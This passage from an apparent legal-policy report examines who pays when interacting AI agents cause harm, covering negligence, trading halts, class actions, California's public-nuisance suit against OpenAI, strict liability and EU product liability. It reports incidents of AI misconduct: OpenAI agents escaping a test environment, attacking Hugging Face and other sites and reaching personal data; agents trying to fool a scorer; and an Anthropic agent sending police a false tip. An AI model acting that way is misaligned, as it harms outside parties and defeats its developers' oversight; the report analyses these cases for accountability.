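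The operator would also need to know whose agents it was admitting. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests requiring every agent that makes a contract or transaction to be registered to a person or organisation legally accountable for everything the agent does. Without registration, a banned owner could return with a new agent.

In the United States, such a duty would probably need a statute. Courts there do not usually require one party to protect strangers from someone else, and Section 230, a federal law, protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post. It is less clear whether Section 230 covers everything a user's agent posts. Courts have also largely protected stock exchanges from private lawsuits over regulatory decisions such as halting trading. Britain's *Online Safety Act* shows that a legislature can impose duties on platforms directly.

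A badly designed duty could give operators an excuse to exclude agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that a platform may restrict automated use to prevent fraud, protect privacy or manage the load on its systems. But it warns that a blanket ban on agents that users have authorised may also protect the platform from competition. An operator that had to pay for harmful interactions between agents, and lost little by excluding them, would be tempted to exclude them all. A statute could reduce this risk by listing the controls operators are expected to use and requiring them to give reasons for a ban.

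This approach fails when nobody runs the place where the agents interact. The German petrol stations competed on public roads with prices anyone could see, and many business agents will deal with each other by email.

### Trading halts and checks at the gate

Financial regulators have some rules that apply without proof of carelessness. American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%, except late in the afternoon. If it reaches 20%, they close for the day. Nobody has to work out which trader started the fall, and the halt applies to careful and careless traders alike.

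The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. A broker that gives customers a direct connection to an exchange must check their orders before they reach the exchange, and block those that exceed a preset credit limit or look like mistakes. The broker must control these checks itself. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), American and European rules on automated trading together also require emergency off switches, surveillance for market manipulation and thorough records.

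These rules work only if companies comply with them. In August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC later fined it $12 million for breaking the market access rule. The case still shows an advantage over negligence, because the regulator could act without finding an injured third party or proving their losses.

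Trading agents already fall under these rules if they trade on regulated markets, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reports that the published designs it examined lack controls that are already mandatory for automated trading. It also found no study that measures how far problems in these agents would spread to the rest of the market.

A check on each broker's orders would catch a runaway agent like Knight's software, but not 3,000 agents that each place a modest, sensible order to sell, because every order would pass. Only a trading halt or a limit on the whole group can address their combined selling. Regulators have begun to ask about correlated trading by AI agents.

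Outside finance, a similar system would need a checkpoint that agents have to pass through. Payment companies are an obvious choice to run it, because they could hold a purchase when a buyer's spending suddenly multiplies. That would have stopped the bakery's agent from buying eight years' supply of flour, but it would do nothing about false accusations on a social platform, which involve no payment.

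A halt also needs a reliable sign of trouble. In share trading, that sign can be a large fall in a share index, a single number that everyone can see. A sudden rise in medicine orders is harder to interpret, because it might mean that two agents are reacting to each other or that there is a flu epidemic. A mistaken halt in medicine orders could leave patients without treatment, whereas in share trading it usually just delays a sale. Someone would therefore have to decide in advance which orders continue during a halt.

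Finally, someone needs the legal power to order the halt. *The Law of Stop* (2026) surveyed forty legal instruments to see who may halt an AI system and what the order applies to. It found no halting power in Utah's 2024 AI law or in twelve states' laws on conversational AI and companion chatbots. The EU's AI Act has one, but it applies to individual AI systems. To stop the trading agents' crash, a regulator would need power over the whole market, because each of the 3,000 agents would pass an inspection.

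## How could the duty be enforced?

Victims, attorneys general and regulators can all act against a careless developer. Victims can sue for compensation for their losses. Attorneys general and regulators can make a company change how it works, sometimes before anyone is hurt, though any penalties usually go to the government. They can also deal better with harm that many agents spread across many people.

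| | Private negligence suit | Public suit, as in California | Regulator, as in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who acts** | The victim | The state's attorney general | Ofcom |
| **What they must prove** | Duty, breach, causation and a recognised loss | A misleading or otherwise unlawful practice, or a public nuisance | Failure to carry out a statutory duty |
| **What can follow** | Damages | Court orders, penalties, surrender of profits | Fines, required changes, restricted access to the service |
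| **Many agents** | The victim has to trace the harm through them | The state can challenge the company's conduct as a whole | The regulator can examine safeguards without an accident to trace |
| **Many victims** | A class action, if their claims are similar enough | The state need not find each victim | The regulator need not find any |

### Small losses and class actions

Suppose a travel site's booking agent and a payment company's agent misread each other's currency codes and overcharge 400,000 travellers by $15 each. Together the travellers lose $6 million, but filing a claim in California's small claims court costs at least $30, twice each traveller's loss.

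A class action lets a few travellers sue on behalf of all of them. In federal court, a judge must normally find that the questions the victims share outweigh those that differ between victims. These travellers have a good chance of meeting that test, because one error hurt them all in the same way. If each had booked through a personal agent with its own instructions and spending limit, the companies would argue that each overcharge needed a separate investigation.

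Federal courts also award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people's files as possible matches for terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the false alerts only for the 1,853 people whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses. If agents passed a false accusation among themselves, the victims might therefore have to show that it had reached someone who could act on it.

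Winning does not ensure that victims are paid. If lawyers took a quarter of the $6 million, each traveller would get $11.25, and the travel site could refund their cards automatically. Motorists who overpaid for petrol would be harder to pay, because nobody has a list of them. They would have to file claims, and few people do. The Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that the median claims rate in the settlements it studied was 9%. The companies may still have to pay the full amount, so a class action can deter carelessness better than it compensates people.

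### Arbitration clauses

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode a California rule against clauses that stopped customers like them from bringing claims as a group.

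Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors*, the Court enforced such a clause even though a restaurant that could recover at most $38,549 would have needed economic evidence costing at least several hundred thousand dollars. Claims about interacting agents could easily cost more to prove than they would recover too, since an expert may have to reconstruct what several companies' systems did.

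Customers can sometimes use these arbitration clauses against the company. In 2020 a federal judge ordered DoorDash, a food delivery company, to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers individually, at a filing fee of $1,900 each. The fees came to about $9.5 million before any arbitrator had heard a case. Many companies have since rewritten their terms to group such claims or slow them down.

A third party who never accepted the terms can normally go to court. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that a woman sued OpenAI for negligence, among other claims, alleging that a user stalked her with ChatGPT's encouragement.

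But agents could make third parties rarer by accepting terms on their users' behalf. An assistant that opens accounts on twenty websites in an afternoon may accept twenty sets of terms, and its user may learn about an arbitration clause only after something has gone wrong. A court would have to decide whether the user had authorised the agent to give up the right to sue.

### Getting the developer's records

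American plaintiffs can demand a company's relevant internal documents before trial, a process called discovery, but first their complaint must make their claim plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit accusing telephone companies of conspiring, because the facts it alleged were mostly that the companies had behaved alike. If businesses' pricing agents collude, customers may also see only similar prices, while the evidence of how the agents reached them is on the companies' servers.

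A plaintiff who gets past this stage can obtain a great deal of evidence. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. But a court cannot order a company to produce a record it never made. If a company loses electronic records, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them. An accidental loss, such as when OpenAI wiped its agents' first July message board while repairing a service, would not justify that instruction.

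In many European countries, plaintiffs have much weaker rights to a company's documents. To address this, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022, which would have left national negligence law in place but changed how victims prove their cases.

A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, lending and critical infrastructure. The victim would first have had to ask the company for the evidence and show that the claim was plausible. The court would have limited the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and protected trade secrets. If the company had disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, which the company could have tried to disprove.

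The directive also contained a presumption of causation. A victim would have had to establish three things:

- The defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI system did or failed to do.
- The system's output, or its failure to produce one, had caused the damage.

The court would then have presumed that the breach led to the output unless the defendant proved otherwise. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove.

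The presumption would have helped most against a single opaque system. In the flooded factory example, where the digger followed one of two outdated maps, the factory could have used the presumption to link each mapping company's carelessness to the map its agent supplied. But it would still have had to prove which map the digger followed, and no record showed that. The disclosure order would have been more useful in a chain of agents, because the factory could have sought one against each company, provided their systems counted as high-risk.

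In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The European Union's new product liability law contains similar rules on evidence, but it applies to defective products, whether or not anyone was careless.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The complaint does not include a negligence claim.

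California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous and deliberately left off protections that its public products have, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for.

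OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other targets named in the suit, including RubyGems, which distributes code to programmers; the German website DseWiki; and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

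Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). These incidents are losses of control, so some may have affected nobody outside OpenAI. The state says it cannot tell how serious they all were because OpenAI refused to give details.

An attorney general can demand records before filing a suit, which private plaintiffs generally cannot. California Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI provided little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to people outside the company. If so, even the state had to write its complaint without most of the records it wanted.

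#### What the state wants

California is asking for civil penalties, the surrender of profits, an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices, and an order to abate (remove) the nuisance. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state also wants damages, but the complaint's title does not include them. Hugging Face would therefore have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

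The penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control against both defendants, they would owe $400,000 in total, a small fraction of the estimated cost of OpenAI's own investigation. If it counted one violation for each of a million users who had seen misleading assurances, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion. California courts have accepted large counts. In 2022 an appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

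#### What the state does not have to prove

California does not have to show that OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty or that carelessness caused Hugging Face's losses. The rule against claims for purely economic loss also does not apply, because California is not seeking compensation for anyone.

To win a deception claim, the state only has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. It need not prove that any particular person believed them or lost money, or that OpenAI intended to deceive. A single false assurance about monitoring could be enough, no matter which of the hundreds of agents did the damage.

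Public nuisance requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The state can ask a court to order the removal of a continuing danger without calculating each victim's losses. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older houses, although nobody had shown which company's paint was in which house. That precedent could help where several developers' agents contribute to one danger. But the court required proof that each company had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it was hazardous, so the case is of little use against developers who took reasonable care.

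The nuisance claim is the riskier of the two. OpenAI can argue that the attack is over, that its new safeguards have removed any continuing danger, and that nuisance law was never meant for software testing. Oklahoma's highest court made a similar point about medicines in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. To decide whether OpenAI acted unreasonably, a court would probably also have to consider the same warnings and missing safeguards as in a negligence case.

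#### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those steps could persuade a judge that a broad injunction is unnecessary. The complaint about being singled out is a weaker defence, because a widespread problem can still be unlawful.

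Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for an injunction over agents that acted outside human control. Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to respond to the practice it challenges.

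States can also sue for negligence, as Florida did in June 2026 when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Two of the suit's ten claims are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state wants damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The suit alleges injuries to people, the kind of harm negligence law handles best.

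California's case is still at its earliest stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December. Bonta defended his decision to sue in a newsletter six days after filing, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The complaint's claims about OpenAI's culture and motives are still allegations, although OpenAI's own reports confirm much of what its agents did.

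### A regulator with a statutory duty to enforce

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, platforms had until 16 March 2025 to complete their first assessments of the risk of illegal content, and the duty to act on those risks took effect the next day. Platforms must also redo the assessment before making a significant change to their service.

Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list suitable precautions. A platform that follows the relevant code counts as complying with the duty. It can choose other measures, but must then record them and be able to show that they meet the duty. A similar code for AI agents could list spending limits, joint testing and handoff logs, so that a small developer would not have to guess what a judge might later consider reasonable. However, a developer could follow an outdated code and still count as compliant while its agents failed in new ways.

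Besides fining companies, Ofcom can demand information and ask a court to make payment services or internet providers cut off a platform. Its early fines were modest. In October 2025 it fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring requests for its risk assessment and revenue figures, and in December it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in the United States, and it refused to pay. Its refusal suggests that a foreign company with no British assets may ignore a fine.

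In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating the social platform X after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. One issue was whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service. The following month, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of such images in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act did not cover every kind of chatbot. A duty written for platforms where users share content can easily fail to cover an agent that sends emails or buys goods.

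### Reports and audits as evidence

American states have mostly given regulators information about what developers do, rather than power over it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

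These laws do not require a developer to take reasonable care. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, but the developer chooses what to promise. A developer that promises continuous monitoring and fails to provide it may pay a penalty, while a competitor that never promised monitoring would not.

The documents could still help someone suing for negligence. A framework that describes joint testing of agents would show that the developer knew about the risk and thought such testing was practical. An auditor's finding that the tests never happened would help even more, because the plaintiff would not have to reconstruct the failure from logs. Incident reports are harder to obtain because California exempts them from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries. A victim may still need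 a court order to see the original report.

The definitions could leave out much of the harm from interacting agents. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused neither. The law's definition also covers models that deceive their developer in ways that increase catastrophic risk, but not during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents tried to fool a scorer during a hacking test, and lawyers could dispute whether the test was designed to elicit that. Millions of small overcharges would clearly fall outside the definition.

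### When the company cannot pay

A judgment is worth no more than the company can pay. Suppose a small developer has $5 million, and its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected harm is $5 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $50,000 a year. Spending $1 million a year to remove the risk would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the company twenty times what it saved.

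Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the developer had to insure against the whole $500 million, a fair premium would be about $5 million a year, and the precaution would pay for itself by lowering the premium, as long as the insurer could verify it. A developer that could afford neither the premium nor the precaution would have to close or take on safer work. But the required cover has to be large enough. California requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of liability insurance per injured person, and a single hospital stay can cost more than that.

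Nuclear power provides a model for covering losses too large for one company. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large American reactor must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A similar fund for AI developers could pay victims without establishing whose agent had failed. But careful developers would pay for harm caused by careless ones, and deciding who has to join would be much harder because there are far more companies that build agents than the fewer than one hundred reactors.

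Insurers are cautious about AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general business insurance that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that covers almost any use of AI, for several kinds of liability policy. If a company's AI purchasing agent causes an accident, the company's usual insurance may therefore no longer cover it.

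Some specialists sell cover instead. Armilla, a Canadian company, offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has offered up to $50 million of cover for AI agents, linked to an audit against the company's own safety standard. Linking cover to an audit gives developers a financial reason to accept outside testing even where no law requires it. But $50 million is less than many of the losses that worry lawmakers, and OpenAI had reportedly arranged no more than $300 million of cover for AI risks by late 2025.

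Agents can also fail together, which is harder to insure against. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss every year. It would pay an average of about $10 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $25 million. If a flaw in a shared model causes all the losses at once, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and owes $10 billion about once in a thousand years. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that caused 10,000 losses. An insurer could limit that exposure by capping the number of customers who rely on any one model, if it knew which models their agents used.

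## Would strict liability or advance regulation work better?

Strict liability would work better than negligence when one company's agents do the damage, because the victim would not have to prove that the company was careless. It would help less with open populations of agents, where advance rules can limit the whole group before it hurts anyone. Chains of agents from different companies probably need both, because even under strict liability the victim must show whose agent caused the loss. American legislators have begun to combine the two approaches, but so far only in drafts.

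### The case for strict liability

In many places, the owner of a tiger is strictly liable if it hurts someone, which means the owner has to pay whatever precautions they took. Kahn (2026) gives this example in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat the most advanced AI systems in a similar way.

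Weil is concerned about harm that no known precaution would prevent. Under negligence law, victims bear this harm themselves. Strict liability would make the developer pay for it, which would give the developer a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of, and to delay a release if it found none.

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute by treating the development of the most advanced AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under the Restatement's test, an activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is uncommon. Some accidents between agents fit the first condition very well. Whether the second is met depends on which activity a court considers, because many people use AI agents but only a few companies train the most advanced models.

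The same test shows a limit of Weil's proposal, which concerns physical harm. A court that adopted the proposal could still reject a claim from a business whose money two AI agents had misdirected. Covering that loss would require a statute or a further change in judge-made law.

Compensation also cannot deter companies from risking harm so large that none of them could pay for it. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages when a modest accident reveals the risk of a much worse one. Suppose an accident costs $1 million, and the same flaw had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The expected cost of that catastrophe was $10 million, so the court would add that amount to the award.

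The Hugging Face attack could be a candidate for punitive damages, because the agents might have tampered with models that many other people use. But Weil's calculation depends on how likely that was, which nobody knows. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional.

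### When every developer was careful

Strict liability would compensate the patients in the pharmacy example, who get nothing under negligence law if neither developer installs a checking system. If the developers split the $2 million yearly cost of the injuries equally, each would pay $1 million.

Neither developer would gain by acting alone. If only one installed a system, it would pay $1.4 million, which is $0.6 million for the system plus half of the remaining $1.6 million in injuries. If both installed one, injuries would fall to $0.4 million and each developer would pay $0.8 million. An agreement would therefore save each developer $0.2 million a year, whereas under negligence law it would cost each $0.6 million. Strict liability gives the two companies a reason to negotiate, though it does not coordinate them.

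The result is worse in the trading example, where each agent earns its owner $30,000 a year. If the owners had to split the expected losses from crashes equally, each would pay $15,000 at 1,500 agents, the best number for the market as a whole. Adding another agent would still be profitable, so owners would keep adding them until there were 3,000 and the share for each had reached $30,000.

This happens because a new owner pays an average share, while its agent also increases what everyone else pays. Investors who lost money in a crash would receive compensation, but the market would still have twice as many agents as it should. A yearly fee set by the exchange can avoid this excess by charging each owner for the harm that one more agent adds.

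### Two drafts in Congress

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

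That is close to what Weil wants. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that, under current law, nobody might have to pay when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted. Ramakrishnan identifies much the same gap but would fill it by extending the duty of care, so a careful developer would still pay nothing.

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act combines liability with advance regulation. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could adopt stronger protections, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

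A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers to halt models would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

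The word "unintended" fits the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI meant its agents to work alone in a closed test. The bakery that went bankrupt after two purchasing agents kept outbidding each other for flour is a harder case. The other bakery's agent was supposed to buy more when it detected a shortage, so its developer would say it worked as intended. Buying flour from a willing mill is also hardly an action "against" a competitor.

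Under either draft, someone harmed by several companies' agents could sue each developer without proving that it was careless, but would still have to show that each agent contributed to the harm. Unless the final legislation includes its own rule for dividing the loss, state law would apply, and many states divide losses by percentage of fault. That method is awkward to apply if nobody was at fault, so a jury might have to compare how much each agent contributed or divide the loss equally.

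Some advocates want legislators to settle this. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, recommended joint and several liability to Senate leaders. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would authorise such liability for the companies in the "value chain" of a frontier model that caused harm.

A value chain usually runs from the company that trained a model to the businesses that build on it and sell the result. In the flood case, the planning agent and the digging agent might run on different models and so belong to different value chains. The factory could then collect from every company behind the digging agent but still have to divide its claim between the two agents.

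### Europe's new product liability rules

European Union law already includes a broader form of strict liability. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

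A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, a court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products likely to be used with it, including products connected to it. This requirement is especially useful for interacting agents. If a pharmacy's agent regularly deals with a wholesaler's agent, the developer of the pharmacy's agent cannot insist that a court assess that agent in isolation.

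The directive also deals with several contributors:

- If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover the whole amount from any of them.
- A company's liability to the victim does not shrink because somebody else's act or omission also contributed.
- A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek repayment from that company, and the agreement is binding.

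A patient who received the wrong medicine could sue the developer of either agent if that agent was defective and helped cause the injury. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. This presumption could make up for some missing evidence about the handoff between the agents.

The directive would not cover most of the losses that interacting agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help Hugging Face, the bakery or the flooded factory. It covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses it exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data, unless the victim uses it for any professional purpose. It does not cover purely economic loss, so motorists who overpaid for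 petrol would recover nothing either.

A careful developer can still avoid liability in most cases by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The test is what anyone could have known, so published experiments on agents' failures weaken the defence even for a developer that never read them.

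European politicians are already discussing the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about these gaps, which include how to divide responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Recent incidents have also drawn attention to harm that agents cause during testing, before a company has sold anything.

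### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence should remain the main basis for liability, partly because it considers an activity's benefits to other people. Suppose a carefully built model produces benefits worth $100 million a year. Its developer keeps $30 million, and users and their customers receive the rest. The model also causes $40 million of harm a year that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Releasing it leaves society $60 million better off each year, but under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million a year and might withdraw it. Under negligence law, the developer would keep its $30 million.

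A supporter of strict liability can answer that the developer could raise its prices, since users who gain $70 million should be willing to pay another $10 million. That works only if the people who benefit are paying customers, so it would not work for a model that anyone can download for free, or for a discovery that helps patients who never used the model.

A better answer is that the government could subsidise useful models. It seems unfair to make injured strangers bear $40 million of harm so that others can benefit. But an official would have to estimate the benefits to set the subsidy, and could get them badly wrong. Negligence law also requires an estimate, but only for the decision the victim challenges.

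Strict liability would cost developers more if it covered misuse. If a criminal used a model to write convincing emails for a fraud, the developer could be liable under a broad rule for the stolen money. Legislators could exclude such cases, and the SAFE draft's focus on unintended actions may do so. It is less clear whether that exclusion would apply when one person's agent manipulates another's, because the attacker intended the result but the developer and owner of the manipulated agent did not.

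Ramakrishnan also objects to relying on product liability, the form of strict liability that American courts know best. It may not cover a developer's internal use of a model, some open releases, or how a developer stores and transmits a model's weights, the numbers that contain what it has learned. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards, but product liability might not apply because nobody had sold a defective product. Negligence law can cover careless storage and internal testing, and his malfunction rule would bring it closer to strict liability by letting juries infer carelessness from an agent's behaviour.

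His approach is better suited to handling many kinds of accidents than to handling large numbers of them. A general duty of care can cover an unexpected kind of accident without an amendment, which is useful because agents can do so many things. But each victim would still have to dispute what care was reasonable, and that could cost more than many of the losses that interacting agents cause.

### Open models and small companies

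An open model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Its developer may earn nothing from each copy and usually cannot monitor the copies or switch them off. If the developer had to pay for any harm the copies caused, it might stop releasing open models. Kahn lists this among the main disadvantages of strict liability.

One answer is that the lack of control is a reason to think harder before releasing a model. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models, which compete with OpenAI's paid products. Another answer is to limit the developer's liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability would not treat the original developer as the manufacturer once a third party has substantially altered the model. The European directive excludes free and open-source software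 that its developer supplies outside commercial activity.

Both limits could leave victims without a defendant who can pay. Suppose 500 people download the same open model and connect it to their email accounts, and their agents harm someone by repeating a false accusation. A court would have to decide whether adding tools and instructions substantially altered the model. If it did, the victim might have to sue 500 individuals, many of whom could not pay.

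A single strict liability claim could ruin a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model, even though the start-up may be unable to inspect or correct that model. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that small companies already carry too much of the risk, because large developers use contracts to push responsibility onto them. Its separate bill on strict liability is aimed at catastrophic harm and at companies that develop and release the most powerful systems.

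That protects small companies from the new rule, but a large developer could still pay the victim and then demand the money from a start-up under an indemnity in their contract. The Institute for Law & AI therefore suggests considering limits on powerful developers' use of indemnities. Joint liability could also hurt small companies, since a victim might collect the full damages from a solvent start-up if the larger company had failed.

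Kahn also mentions that AI companies might respond by moving into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to do the work itself. This would reduce competition, but it might make accidents between agents easier to deal with. If one developer took over the planning, mapping and digging in the flood case, all the agents involved would belong to one company, and the factory would know whom to sue.

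### Would developers stop looking for problems?

Ramakrishnan's most serious warning is that the threat of lawsuits, under strict liability as well as negligence, gives the leading developers a reason not to investigate what their own models might do, and to say little about anything they find. Society depends heavily on those developers to make such discoveries. He calls relying on liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

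An episode from October 2026 supports both sides of this argument. Anthropic disclosed that one of its internal agents had tried to complete State Department visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Kahn, the company appears to have discovered this only months later, when it reviewed its agents' logs. The White House responded by warning companies about late disclosure, but a company that had never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose.

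Whether the warning applies more strongly to interaction depends on who would do the testing. Suppose two developers could test their agents together for $200,000 each. There is a 10% chance that the pair has a fault, which would cause $10 million of injuries and which the developers could fix for $250,000 each. Testing, and fixing the fault if there is one, would cost an expected $450,000 combined and prevent $1 million of expected harm, so it is worthwhile.

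If a court would regard an undiscovered fault as unforeseeable, negligence law gives neither developer a reason to test. Strict liability does better. If the two split any claims equally, both should want to test, because each can expect to pay $500,000 without the test, compared with $225,000 for the test and any repair.

This calculation assumes that every victim can trace the injury to the two agents. If victims could trace only 40% of the harm, each developer's expected bill without the test would fall to $200,000, and skipping the test would be slightly cheaper than running it. Harm from interactions between different companies' agents is often hard to trace, so strict liability gives developers the least incentive to test the interactions that most need testing.

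Other facts support the same conclusion. Researchers can often examine a single public model without its developer's help, and users complain when it behaves strangely. But a fault that appears only when two particular business agents interact may go unnoticed until it causes a loss. A joint test also needs both companies' consent, so a cautious lawyer at either one can block it. The test would also leave each company with a report it could use to blame the other.

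Ramakrishnan's concern about investigation is no stronger for a group of agents from one company than for a single agent, because the developer can test its agents together in private and fix whatever it finds without asking anyone. The concern is therefore most serious for chains and open populations.

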